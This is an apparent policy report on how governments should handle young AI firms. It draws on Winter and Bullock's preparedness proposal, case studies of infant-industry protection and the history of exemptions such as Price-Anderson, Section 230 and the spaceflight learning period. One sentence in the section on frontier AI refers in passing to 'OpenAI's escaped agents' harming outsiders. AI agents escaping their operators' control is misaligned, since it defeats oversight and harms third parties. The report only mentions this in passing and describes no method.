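Winter and Bullock propose reducing the risk of waiting through "radical optionality", in which a government avoids heavy regulation for now but builds the ability to regulate well if it has to. They argue that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will start too late.

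They would first have developers publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones privately to the federal government, with auditors later checking them. They estimate that one reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Employees could warn the government about serious dangers without fear of dismissal, even if their employer had broken no law. Congress would give CAISI, the federal center that tests models, a legal basis and more money. The government would also set security standards to prevent the theft of models and keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies.

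In the two-period example, this kind of preparation makes officials less likely to miss the harm. Suppose they have a 30 percent chance of missing it but can always pass the rule once they notice. Waiting then yields about $13.5 billion, less than regulating at once. If better reporting cuts that chance to 10 percent, waiting yields about $14.2 billion and becomes the better choice.

Winter and Bullock also want definitions that officials can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on its base model's final training run. Winter and Bullock would override state laws only after the federal government had decided on its own approach to the same problem. Congress passed only 27 laws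 in 2023, so if it blocked state laws first, it might not replace them for years.

One objection they answer is that officials who have the means to regulate will find reasons to do it. They reply that reporting and testing are hard to abuse and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. That is less reassuring after June 2026, when the administration itself took Anthropic's models off the market. They worry more that a government could use its new capacity to punish opponents or entrench itself, so they don't propose wider emergency powers.

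Another objection is that agencies that can rewrite rules quickly are less accountable to the public. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this trade-off, but they expect an unprepared government to act even less democratically in a crisis. They also argue that private oversight of AI would still need government, because somebody must license the private bodies and only a government can compel a company that refuses to cooperate.

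Supporters of immediate strict rules object that preparation does not prevent harm in the meantime. Winter and Bullock answer that governments have a poor record of predicting technology, that new technologies have usually done more good than harm, and that the preparatory measures they propose have a better chance than strict rules of becoming law. The last point is a good reason for supporters of strict rules to back those measures too, but not a reason to stop seeking strict rules. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation could no longer be enough if dire risks appeared.

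The proposal helps officials notice harm more than it helps them act on it. An agency that discovers a danger might still have to ask Congress for a new law, and Winter and Bullock themselves say Congress passes few. As a remedy, they briefly suggest passing rules in advance that take effect only if a specified event occurs. That could lower q considerably, but they don't say what the event should be.

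## Did protected industries grow up?

Economists have studied few protected industries closely enough to tell whether they grew up, and even fewer closely enough to tell whether protection was worth the cost. Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare (2009), in *Trade, Foreign Investment, and Industrial Policy for Developing Countries*, found very few studies that applied either part of the Mill–Bastable test, which requires that an industry eventually survive without protection and that the gains exceed the cost. Among the best-documented cases, some industries became world leaders, one improved for years without catching up, and at least two caught up at a cost greater than the benefit.

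### Comparing one industry with another

The simplest test is to compare industries within one country and see whether those with more protection improved faster. In a 1982 study, Anne Krueger and Baran Tuncer did this for Turkey, using data from 1963 to 1976, when the government was restricting imports to build up domestic manufacturing. They measured how fast each industry's output grew relative to the labor, materials and equipment it used. They found no systematic tendency for the more protected industries to improve faster.

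Krueger and Tuncer's *An Empirical Test of the Infant Industry Argument* presented its data without a formal statistical test. In a 1994 comment on the article, Ann Harrison calculated simple correlations from the same figures and found that productivity grew significantly faster where protection had increased more. Krueger and Tuncer replied that the difference was too small to make protection worthwhile. Harrison was right about the correlation, but the reply concerns Bastable's condition. An industry can improve a little faster behind a tariff without ever making up for the higher prices its customers paid.

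Even a strong correlation would not show what protection did, because governments don't choose industries at random. Suppose textile makers grow by 4 percent a year without help. Makers of car parts can't find trained workers and would grow by only 1 percent, so the government protects them and they grow by 3 percent. The protected industry grows more slowly than the unprotected one, although protection tripled its growth. The economist Dani Rodrik has criticized comparisons between industries on these grounds. Such comparisons can also overstate the benefit of protection if officials choose industries that were about to boom anyway.

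Turkey protected its industries until 1980, when a severe political and economic crisis led to liberalization, according to Pamuk's *Inward Oriented Development after World War II*. The policy ended because of that crisis, not because the industries were ready for free trade.

Comparisons elsewhere give mixed results. The Cato Institute's *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great* compares historical US tariffs with output per worker in each industry. It finds no evidence that higher tariffs raised productivity and some evidence that they reduced it. But Harris, Keay and Lewis found in 2015 that Canadian tariffs aimed at certain infant industries promoted productivity growth after 1879. Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare report that productivity usually rises when governments remove protection. Individual firms become more productive, and better firms may also win business from worse ones.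 This suggests that many protected firms had been performing below their ability, but it doesn't show whether they would have existed without protection.

### Growing without catching up

Brazil's military government began protecting domestic computer makers in 1977 and shut foreign companies out of the microcomputer market. Brazilian firms sold copies of American machines instead, mostly Apples and IBM PCs.

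Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, used prices that a São Paulo newspaper had published for 513 computer models between 1984 and 1992. Comparing average prices would have been of little use because the computers kept changing, so they estimated how much each feature, such as memory or a hard disk, added to a computer's price. They could then price the same machine in Brazil and in the United States. According to their 1993 draft, a computer that would have cost $1,000 in the United States in 1984 cost about $1,870 in Brazil.

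The Brazilian industry improved quickly. Until 1990, the price of a given level of performance fell by about 4.6 percent a quarter. But foreign computers were improving too. In 1985 Brazilian buyers got the value for money that Americans had got in mid-1981, and by 1990 they were more than five years behind. Unlike the bicycle company in the earlier example, which had to match a fixed price of $100, Brazil's computer makers had to match a price that kept falling.

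Other protective rules made the computer makers' task harder. The government required them to buy components from Brazilian suppliers, who charged two to five times the world price for basic items such as transistors and picture tubes. Protecting component makers in effect taxed the computer makers the government was also trying to help. Brazil's car makers and other exporters suffered too, because the same laws covered the computer-controlled machine tools they needed.

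Luzio and Greenstein estimated that protection deprived computer buyers of benefits worth nearly 20 percent of domestic spending on microcomputers. Their earlier draft put the loss at about a third, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. The estimate excludes Brazilian producers' gains, which Luzio and Greenstein expected to be only a fraction of buyers' losses. The industry therefore failed Mill's condition and, almost certainly, Bastable's.

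Fernando Collor was elected after promising to phase out the protection by the end of 1992, and he began dismantling it after taking office in 1990. Prices then fell by about 15 percent a quarter. Some firms shut down product lines, many engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed eventually became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinational companies. The surviving firms came much closer to international standards within two years than the industry had in the previous thirteen. The law was also becoming less effective by then. By one estimate, smugglers supplied 65 percent of the PC market in 1991.

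### Growing up early, at a loss

American tinplate used to be a favorite example of a tariff that worked. Tinplate is thin iron or steel sheet coated with tin, which manufacturers used for food cans and oil drums. In 1864 Congress set a duty equivalent to more than 50 percent, but the Treasury secretary decided that a clerk had put a comma in the wrong place and that the duty covered only tinplate coated with another metal as well, which nobody made. Importers of ordinary tinplate therefore paid 15 percent, and the American industry went without much protection for a quarter of a century. Three American firms began making tinplate in the early 1870s, and all three had closed by 1877.

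In 1890 Congress adopted a proposal from William McKinley, the future president, that raised the duty on tinplate from about 30 percent to more than 70 percent. Canners, roofers and Standard Oil fought it, since they would pay more for tinplate when there was not yet an American industry to benefit. To meet that objection, Senator Spooner of Wisconsin added a condition that tinplate would become duty-free in October 1897 unless American output had reached a third of imports in one of the six preceding years. In return for Spooner's vote, the first company to enter the industry agreed to open its mills to prospective competitors and their engineers, so the deal also spread knowledge between firms.

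The industry easily passed Spooner's test. American output matched imports by 1896 and made up nearly 90 percent of the market by 1899. By about 1910 American tinplate was cheaper than British, and the country had become a net exporter. But the test could end protection only if the industry failed, so an industry that passed kept its duty with no end date. Congress cut the duty in 1894 but raised it again in 1897, when the industry was already firmly established.

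NPR interviewed the economist Douglas Irwin for Woods and Wong's *President McKinley implemented steep tariffs to protect industry. Did they work?* (2025). In a 2000 study, Irwin examined what would have happened without the higher duty. He found that the industry's own experience had little to do with its success. Doubling its cumulative output lowered costs by only about 2 percent, no more than a 3 percent fall in the price of iron would have. In his main estimates, British experience reduced American costs far more than American experience did, though other versions of the calculation gave less precise results. American firms could hire Welsh workers and buy Welsh machines, so they didn't have to learn the trade from scratch.

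Expensive iron had been the real obstacle to making tinplate in the United States. Iron and steel made up nearly three-quarters of the cost of tinplate, and for most of the 1880s American iron bars cost about 70 percent more than British ones, partly because of American tariffs. That gap almost disappeared during the 1890s. Irwin estimated that without McKinley's duty, the industry would still have emerged because of cheaper iron, but about ten years later than it did.

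So the duty gave the country about ten more years of tinplate production. Irwin added up the producers' profits, the extra cost to buyers and the change in tariff revenue between 1891 and 1900. He found a net loss of between $10 million and $30 million in 1891 dollars, depending on the interest rate and on what Welsh tinplate would have cost without the duty. He acknowledged that the calculations were rough, but every version showed a loss. A lower duty might have produced a gain by offsetting the high price of iron, and removing the duties on iron would have been better still.

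Whether protection meets Bastable's condition can depend on whether the industry would have matured without it. In the example based on Melitz's model, a bicycle industry brought the country $15 million a year, or $300 million over 20 years, and learning cost $200 million, so protection was worthwhile. But if cheaper steel would have made the industry competitive after ten years without any costly learning, protection would account for only the first ten years of gains, or $150 million, and would fail the condition.

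Protection worked better for American steel rails. Domestic makers could not compete with the British in the 1860s, but they grew quickly behind a tariff that Congress imposed after the Civil War. They became the world leaders, their prices fell below British ones, and Congress reduced the duty in stages and then removed it. Head (1994), in *Infant Industry Protection in the Steel Rail Industry*, simulated free trade and found that American production would not have begun until almost 1913. The tariff hurt the railroads that bought the rails, even in the long run, because their later savings were too small and came too late. Its overall effect on national welfare was positive but fairly small.

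That narrow pass depends heavily on Head's assumption that American firms all learned from one another but not from the British. Irwin thought this assumption might explain why the simulated industry started so late. British iron officials who visited in 1901 reported that many of the industry's American leaders had trained in British works. If those leaders brought British knowledge with them, American production would have begun sooner under free trade than the simulation suggests, and the tariff deserves less credit.

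Other industries also became competitive at too high a price. Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare describe a simulation in which Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman found that Japan's semiconductor industry could not have become a world competitor without a protected home market, but that Japanese consumers lost more than the country gained. Denmark did better with subsidies for wind power. Its industry learned quickly and came to dominate the world market, and the benefits, including environmental ones, exceeded the cost.

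### When war chooses the industry

Réka Juhász used the Napoleonic Wars as something close to an experiment. Between 1803 and 1815, the wars disrupted trade between Britain and the French Empire, and British cotton goods became much harder to get in some French regions than in others. The north gained the most protection, but nobody had chosen it because its cotton industry looked promising. Before the blockade, the south had the largest concentration of spindles, according to the American Economic Association (2017). This makes it easier to separate the effect of protection from the effect of choosing a good industry.

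Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that French regions with more protection added more mechanized spinning capacity during the Napoleonic Wars and still had more long afterwards. An early summary of her work in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* reports that firms in regions with more spinning capacity after the wars were more productive 30 years later, and that French cotton exports rose substantially once the wars ended. The exports are good evidence that the industry had become competitive, since a blockade or tariff at home doesn't help a firm sell abroad.

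France might have acquired the industry eventually even without wartime protection. In an earlier version of the paper, Juhász (2014) found that France and Belgium, which had both been inside the French Empire, still had larger spinning industries in 1850 than continental countries that had not been protected. That makes it less likely that mechanized spinning would have spread everywhere at the same pace. But this comparison between countries is weaker evidence than her comparison of French regions, because countries differ in many other ways.

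The better-protected regions had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. Juhász's results don't settle Bastable's condition, because she studied production and growth rather than what French buyers paid for scarce cotton during the wars. The extra protection ended with the peace of 1815, regardless of the spinners' progress.

South Korea's drive to build heavy industry was deliberate, and it too began partly because of a military threat. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support, and Lane, in *Online Appendix for Manufacturing Revolutions*, describes the resulting fear that American troops would leave the peninsula. The government launched the drive in 1973, targeting steel, nonferrous metals, electronics, machinery, chemicals and shipbuilding. It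 gave these industries tax breaks and cheap long-term loans, and built large industrial complexes for them.

*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) uses the start and end of South Korea's industrial policies to study their effects. The targeted industries expanded and became more competitive internationally, and businesses that bought their products, such as users of Korean steel, benefited too. These gains persisted after the government cut back the policies following President Park Chung-hee's assassination in 1979. This is better evidence that the industries had matured than their growth while the policies were in force, because almost any industry will grow while it receives cheap loans.

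The choice of industries still makes the result harder to interpret. The Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy* says the main aim was to copy Japan's successful move from light to heavy industry. Korean officials could therefore choose industries that had already succeeded in a nearby country, and some of them might have grown well without help. Their success would be more impressive if the main aim had been defense, because a government that wants steel and ships for defense may support them even if they are a poor investment.

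Choi and Levchenko (2021; journal version 2025), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, came closest to applying Bastable's condition. Using records of subsidies to individual firms, they found that subsidized firms grew faster than firms that never received subsidies, even for 30 years after the subsidies ended. They then used a model of the economy to estimate that the drive's benefits exceeded its costs and that South Korea's welfare would have been 3 to 4 percent lower without it. Most of the gain came from learning by doing. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions that firms learn from production and have trouble borrowing, but they fitted the model to data on actual firms.

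Kim, Lee and Shin, in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, found that output, labor productivity and the efficiency of individual plants rose faster in the targeted industries and regions. But they also found a serious problem, which was that resources increasingly went to plants that used them less productively. Suppose one steel plant makes 20 tons per worker and another makes 10, and each has 100 workers, so together they make 3,000 tons. If both plants become 10 percent more efficient, but cheap loans let the worse plant hire 50 workers away from the better one, their combined output falls to 2,750 tons.

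According to a summary of their study on the *Industrial policy* page of VoxDev, a website about research on economic development, the drive would have achieved more without this misallocation and the growing dominance of a few firms. But suppressing productive national champions can also hurt long-run growth, according to a 2026 VoxDev article on big Korean companies. A government can therefore do harm by propping up an inefficient large firm or by holding back an efficient one.

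### What separates the better cases

The table sets the six main cases side by side.

| Industry | Did it become competitive? | Did gains exceed costs? | How did protection end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish manufacturing | Not established | Krueger and Tuncer thought not | National crisis in 1980 |
| Brazilian microcomputers | No | Almost certainly not | A new president dismantled it from 1990 |
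| American tinplate | Yes | No, in Irwin's estimates to 1900 | It passed its test in the 1890s and kept a duty |
| American steel rails | Yes | Yes, narrowly | Congress cut the duty in stages, then removed it |
| French cotton spinning | Yes | Unknown | Peace in 1815 |
| South Korean heavy industry | Yes | Yes, in Choi and Levchenko's model | The government cut it back after the 1979 assassination |

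Access to foreign knowledge seems to have helped. Tinplate makers hired Welshmen, and South Korea followed a path Japan had already taken. Brazil also copied American computers, but it could not copy them fast enough to catch up, because the technology changed so quickly and foreign companies could not build microcomputers in the country.

The price of inputs also mattered. Tinplate prospered once American iron became cheap, while Brazil's computer makers kept paying too much for components. In both industries, their own governments' trade barriers had caused much of the difficulty. Before protecting an industry from foreign competition, a government might therefore check whether it could help more by removing a burden it had imposed itself.

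Selling abroad may have exposed weak firms sooner. South Korea set out to increase exports, whereas Brazil's computer makers sold almost entirely to large domestic companies and public agencies, which could not easily buy smuggled machines. *The Importance of Economic Policy in Development* (Krueger, 1987) compares South Korea with Turkey, whose national income in the mid-1950s was about three times South Korea's and whose exports were fifteen times as large. South Korea is now much richer than Turkey. Trade policy plausibly explains some of this change, but the two countries also differ in schooling, politics and foreign aid, so the comparison can't show how much.

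Competition at home is a less reliable guide to whether a protected industry will grow up. The United States had 57 tinplate producers by 1899, and the industry steadily improved. In Brazil, ten firms supplied about 80 percent of legal microcomputers, and they fell behind. Yet South Korea's drive succeeded even as a few firms gained power.

The industries that matured also didn't share a good procedure for ending protection. The return of peace, an assassination, a national crisis and an election ended protection in four of the six cases. These sudden endings showed researchers which firms could survive, but officials could hardly plan on them. Steel rails were the only case with something like an orderly end to protection, as duties fell while the industry became the world leader. Only the tinplate studies describe a performance test written into the law, and it measured output, when it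 would have been better to test whether American tinplate could compete on price.

Six cases are too few to support a general rule. They suggest at least four explanations for success, so almost any explanation fits at least one case. They are also unrepresentative, since economists tend to study industries that succeeded or failed spectacularly and left good records. An industry that a tariff kept alive at a small loss for fifty years would attract less attention, though it may have cost its customers more in total.

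The reviews have been cautious. Harrison and Rodríguez-Clare found little evidence that countries gain from "hard" policies, such as tariffs and subsidies that distort prices. They preferred "soft" policies that help firms solve shared problems in industries where a country already has an advantage. Their review came before the main studies by Juhász, Lane, and Choi and Levchenko, which strengthen the case that temporary protection or subsidy can have lasting effects. Only the model by Choi and Levchenko shows that the gains exceeded the costs, and it concerns loans and subsidies more than tariffs.

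The successes are also most informative about countries that are catching up. Juhász cautioned, in the American Economic Association's account of her work, that the argument applies only to countries that are not already at the technological frontier. France could imitate British spinning machines and South Korea could imitate Japanese steelworks, but American frontier AI developers have no more advanced foreign industry to imitate. Danish wind power may be the closest precedent for protecting a young technology that went on to lead the world. But its cleaner electricity benefited people who weren't the turbine makers' customers, whereas OpenAI's escaped agents harmed outsiders.

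## What became of exemptions given to other young technologies?

Exempting a new industry from a legal duty is a closer precedent for light-touch regulation than a tariff. Congress set end dates for three of the five exemptions described here, and all three exemptions are still in force. Section 230, the liability shield for websites, never had an end date and remains in force, though it has been narrowed. The Supreme Court, not Congress, ended the fifth exemption, which spared out-of-state sellers from collecting sales tax.

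### The cap on nuclear liability

In the 1950s, the threat of enormous claims after an accident kept private companies out of nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to remove that threat and ensure that victims could collect some compensation. Reitze and Rowe (1987), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, describe the law as encouragement for a new commercial industry.

Reactor owners had to buy all the liability insurance available, which was $60 million in 1957, and the government promised another $500 million. Victims had no claim on anyone for damages above that $560 million. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the industry, Senator Clinton Anderson said the law's drafters picked the figure because they didn't want to frighten the country or Congress to death.

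The government could offer this protection to new reactors for ten years, until August 1, 1967. The magazine explains that Congress expected the industry to be confident enough by then to accept the risk. Instead, Congress extended the law by ten years in 1965, ten more in 1975 and fifteen in 1988, according to *Senate Report 109-99*. After a stopgap extension for commercial reactors, a 2005 energy act extended the law through 2025.

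The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, recommended in 2021 that Congress extend the Price-Anderson Act by ten years instead of the usual twenty because companies were starting to deploy new kinds of reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, asked for 40 to 50 years or a permanent law. In 2024 Congress added 40 years in a government spending act, so the exemption, first granted for ten years, is now set to last 108 years, through 2065.

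If the government's authority to protect new reactors expired, reactors that already have the protection would keep it for as long as they operate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). That authority lapsed in August 1987, and Congress didn't renew it until 1988, but existing owners lost no protection.

The source of the money has changed a great deal. Today the plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million after a nuclear accident. The owners of all 95 large reactors then contribute up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion, and a surcharge can bring the total, including the insurance, to $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for any damage above that.

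The 1975 renewal began what a White House memo in the Ford Library (1975) describes as a gradual transfer of the burden from government to private sources. Each new reactor added a contributor to the industry's pool, so the government's share shrank as the industry grew. For large reactors, that share has been effectively zero since 1982, according to *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson* (Doane, 2021). This part of the protection gradually ended without another vote, much like the quota in Melitz's model, but the cap on what victims can claim remained.

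### The ban on taxing internet access

Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1998 to keep state and local taxes from burdening a new medium. A state could not add sales tax to a customer's monthly internet bill, or tax a book bought online more heavily than the same book in a shop. Thirteen states that already taxed internet access could continue to do so. The ban was to last three years. The act set up a commission on electronic commerce.

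The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* lists eight extensions, after which Congress removed the end date altogether.

| When Congress acted | New end date | What carried the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | November 1, 2003 | Its own bill |
| 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Its own bill |
| 2007 | November 1, 2014 | Its own bill |
| September 2014 | December 11, 2014 | Temporary spending law |
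| December 2014 | October 1, 2015 | Annual spending law |
| September 2015 | December 11, 2015 | Temporary spending law |
| December 2015 | December 22, 2015 | Temporary spending law |
| December 2015 | October 1, 2016 | Annual spending law |
| February 2016 | None | Customs and trade law |

Bills to make the ban permanent had stalled over party disputes and the separate question of sales tax on online shopping. So in December 2015 the Senate added the text to a customs bill that was sure to become law, as Consumerist's *President Signs Bill Making Internet Service Tax Ban Permanent* (2016) reported.

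The economic case for the ban had probably weakened by then. Each new user also benefited everyone already online, who had one more person to write to or trade with. That resembles the external benefit in Kemp's condition. But some scholars argue that the benefit from an additional user shrinks as the internet grows, and only about 6 percent of people cited cost as their reason for staying offline. Most subscribers would have paid for access even with the tax. By one estimate, states and cities gave up as much as $6.5 billion a year in revenue, assuming that all of them would have taxed access.

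The exemption also grew. Some states had begun taxing DSL, an early kind of broadband, as a telephone service, and in 2004 Congress brought it under the ban. By 2016 only seven states still used their old right to tax internet access, which earned them a combined $563 million a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* gives June 30, 2020 as the end of that right. Congress let this exception to the ban expire on schedule, so the ban then covered every state.

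### Section 230 and the dispute over its purpose

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, though victims can still sue whoever wrote the post. Christopher Cox, then a Republican congressman, wrote it with Ron Wyden, a Democrat. Cox (2022) explains in *Section 230* that New York courts had excused platforms that left everything up but not platforms that removed offensive posts, so a company took on more legal risk by trying to keep its site civil. Cox and Wyden wanted to remove this incentive not to moderate. Congress set no end date for the protection.

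Critics often argue that Congress passed Section 230 to protect an infant industry that has since grown up. The Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* similarly describes a law designed for "nascent online forums" that now covers huge global platforms. Google and Facebook did not exist when the law passed in 1996. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, rejected this account in 2020 as an "urban legend". They said they had aimed to recognize that it was implausible for every website to check everything its users posted each day, and that the growth in posts since then had made the law more necessary. Goldman (2026) quotes their statement with approval in *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary*.

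But at a Cato Institute event in February 2026, Wyden said, "What Chris and I were interested in was protecting startups," and added that big companies could always take care of themselves, according to SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026).

Wyden may have wanted to help start-ups without intending the help to end when they grew. Checking users' posts gets harder as a website grows, whereas a beginner's high costs fall, so the problem could justify a permanent law. Still, the largest platforms can afford far more checking than any website could in 1996, which gives critics a reason to argue that the law should treat those companies differently, even if they are wrong about its original purpose.

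Congress has narrowed Section 230 twice. In 2018 it removed the protection for promoting commercial sex, and in 2025 it required platforms to take down intimate images after a complaint. In 2024 a federal appeals court narrowed the protection further in a case against TikTok. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham have proposed repealing Section 230 two years after their bill becomes law. The delay would give companies time to adapt, or to persuade Congress to pass a replacement. The bill lapses in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

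Goldman thinks a repeal of Section 230 would pass by overwhelming margins if congressional leaders held a vote, because no powerful group still defends the law in public. If he is right, the law has lasted partly because it stays in force unless Congress votes to repeal it. Even Wyden doesn't want AI developers to have the same protection for what their models write.

### The learning period for commercial spaceflight

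In 2004 Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, but barred it from using most of that authority for eight years so that companies could mature without burdensome rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) calls this restriction the learning period, a name Thierer also used for his proposed AI moratorium.

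The spaceflight exemption is narrower than Thierer's version. Companies must tell passengers in writing what the dangers are and that the government has not certified the spacecraft. The FAA can still license launches to protect the public, and it can write a rule after an accident that seriously injures someone on board or nearly does. It chose not to write one after a pilot died in a 2014 test flight.

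Congress first postponed the end of the learning period from 2012 to October 2015 and then, after a stopgap extension, to October 2023. Between September 2023 and December 2024, five more laws moved the date to January, March and May 2024, then to January 2025 and finally to January 1, 2028, according to the amendments listed in *51 U.S.C. Chapter 509*. SpaceNews quotes Senator Eric Schmitt, who sponsored one proposal for a longer extension, praising the learning period's "light touch."

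In 2015 Congress told the FAA to identify signs that the industry was ready and to commission an outside review. The FAA's 2017 list included the number of companies offering flights and whether insurers would cover them, but it set no thresholds for readiness. In 2023 the outside reviewer, the RAND Corporation, recommended letting the learning period expire. That September, the FAA agreed that both the industry and the agency were ready.

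Every American company that flew people commercially disagreed. An advisory committee that included them argued that flights must first become routine and frequent, which "could take decades". GAO, the federal audit office, counted 12 commercial flights with people on board in 2023, up from one in 2020. Congress gave the companies three more years. In April 2025 another committee, set up to gather the industry's advice, again concluded that it was too young for new safety rules.

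It is doubtful that anyone has learned much from the learning period. Companies were supposed to agree on voluntary safety standards, but the FAA found their progress in 2023 "not as advanced as expected", and RAND did not find that the moratorium had helped. Some companies were reluctant to share accident data with competitors. The 2025 committee replied that the standards were advancing about as fast as such a small industry could manage. The FAA thought regulations would speed up this work by giving companies a clear goal and a reason to pursue it.

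The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), updated in November, sets out the choice that Congress will face before 2028. If Congress does nothing, the FAA may start proposing rules, but no rules take effect automatically. In April 2023, the agency expected to need about five years to consult the industry and publish a final rule. If it needed that long starting in January 2028, passengers would have no new safety rules until 2033.

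### Tax-free sales from out of state

The exemption for distant sellers began with mail-order catalogs. In *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court kept an older rule that a state could make a retailer collect sales tax only if the retailer had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. The rule spared sellers from following thousands of local tax codes, and it had no end date. Buyers were supposed to send the tax to their state themselves, but few did. In a state with a 6 percent sales tax, a $100 purchase could therefore cost $6 less online than in a local shop.

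Congress could have changed this rule at any time. In 2013 the Senate voted 69–27 to let states collect the tax, but the House never voted on the bill. South Dakota then passed a law designed to challenge the rule in court. The law applied only to sellers with more than $100,000 in yearly sales in the state, or at least 200 transactions there.

On June 21, 2018, in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the state. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the physical-presence rule had become a "judicially created tax shelter". Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that the old rule had been a mistake, but he dissented because online commerce had grown up around it. He thought Congress should make any change that might disrupt such an important industry. All 45 states with a sales tax now require large out-of-state sellers to collect it.

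### Why exemptions outlast their reasons

Companies usually know exactly what an exemption is worth to them, but the people it harms may be numerous and disorganized, or may not yet know that it harms them.

| Exemption | Who gains most | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability cap | Reactor owners and suppliers | Future victims of an accident that exceeds the cap |
| Ban on taxing internet access | Internet providers and subscribers | States, cities and people who pay other taxes |
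| Section 230 | Websites and people who post on them | People whom users' posts harm |
| Spaceflight learning period | Spacecraft companies | Passengers |
| Tax-free distant sales | Online sellers and their customers | States and local shops |

The cap on nuclear liability is the clearest example. The owners of 95 reactors can hire lobbyists to defend it, but the victims of an accident that hasn't happened can't organize against it. The internet tax ban fits less well, because states knew they were losing revenue. They still failed to end the ban, perhaps because doing so would have added a visible tax to almost every household's internet bill.

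Businesses also adapt to an exemption. The nuclear industry still considers the liability cap a prerequisite for building any new American reactor. Because the Price-Anderson Act covers nuclear accidents, every property and liability insurance policy in the United States excludes them. If Congress repealed the act and did nothing else, a family living near a reactor might be covered by neither the industry's pool nor their own insurance.

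Platforms depend on Section 230 in a similar way. Cox credits it with making possible countless businesses based on what users write. The platforms it protects took 65 percent of American spending on digital advertising in 2024, according to the Milken Institute. The longer an exemption lasts, the more people have invested on the assumption that it will continue, and the harder it becomes to end it on the promised date, which is a form of time inconsistency.

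Congress often renews these exemptions in bills that it can't easily reject. The last five extensions of the internet tax ban were in spending laws, as was the 40-year extension of the nuclear cap. The latest extension of the spaceflight learning period was in the annual defense bill. SpaceNews reported that the same bill extended the government's promise to cover the largest claims from launch accidents. In September 2015, a senator who thought the internet no longer needed its tax ban could oppose the extension only by voting against a bill that kept the government open.

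This means that Congress can renew an exemption without ever voting on whether the industry still needs it. It doesn't prove that the industries sneaked anything past Congress. Legislators put many kinds of provisions into large bills because they pass so few small ones, and some end up there because hardly anyone objects.

*Wayfair* was different because the Supreme Court had created the exemption and could end it without Congress. Courts can't normally strike down a law just because the industry it protects has matured. The groups hurt by the exemption were also unusually well organized. States could calculate their missing revenue and go to court over it, and retail chains wanted their online competitors to charge the same tax. Software had made it much easier to calculate tax in many places, and Amazon, the largest online seller, was already collecting it in every state with a sales tax.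 South Dakota had also spared the smallest sellers, so the Court could end the exemption for large companies without requiring every hobbyist to collect tax.

The cuts to Section 230 also came where victims were easy to identify, such as people whose intimate images others had posted. Congress found it easier to remove immunity for one kind of harm than to decide whether the whole industry had matured.

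### The case that some exemptions worked

An exemption that lasts a long time has not necessarily failed, because Congress may renew a law that serves the public well. The Price-Anderson Act offers the best evidence for this. The owners' pool has never had to pay, since no accident has caused more public damage than a plant's own insurance could cover. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, produced the most claims, which cost about $71 million. After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must give up most of their legal defenses, so victims may receive money faster than through an ordinary lawsuit. Doane, the NRC's senior staff official, concluded that the system had worked for more than 60 years at minimal cost to taxpayers, and her staff found no reason to end it.

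That record is reassuring about small accidents, but the cap matters only in a very large one, which the United States has not had. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima, in Japan, involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would stop at $47.8 billion, leaving victims at least $42 billion short unless Congress paid. Payment could also be slow, because each owner contributes at most $24.7 million a year and would take more than six years to pay its full $158 million.

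The defense has also changed since 1957, when Congress expected reactor owners to accept the risk within ten years. Supporters now defend a permanent compensation system. That may be a good idea for an industry of any age, but if so, Congress should judge it as a permanent policy and compare it with alternatives such as a higher cap. By Mill's standard, an industry that still needs the cap for new reactors after almost seventy years has not graduated.

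A SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze the spaceflight industry's designs and slow the development of safer ones. No passenger has died on an American commercial spaceflight, but the record is too short to settle whether such rules are needed. Even 50 passenger flights without a death would be statistically consistent with a fatal-accident risk as high as about 6 percent per flight. By comparison, American airlines had fewer than 0.15 accidents of any kind per 100,000 scheduled flights in 2023.

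The learning period is easier to defend than an exemption covering people on the ground would be, because passengers know that they are taking a risk. The FAA may protect people on the ground at any time. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws did not distinguish between willing customers and outsiders in this way.

Section 230 has probably brought the largest public benefit of the five, since it lets millions of people publish without a lawyer approving each post. Some of the harm has fallen on people who were defamed or harassed online. The benefits and harms are hard to compare, but a person could reasonably want to keep Section 230 permanently without believing that Google still needs the protection given to a young industry.

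### AI companies' lobbying and campaign money

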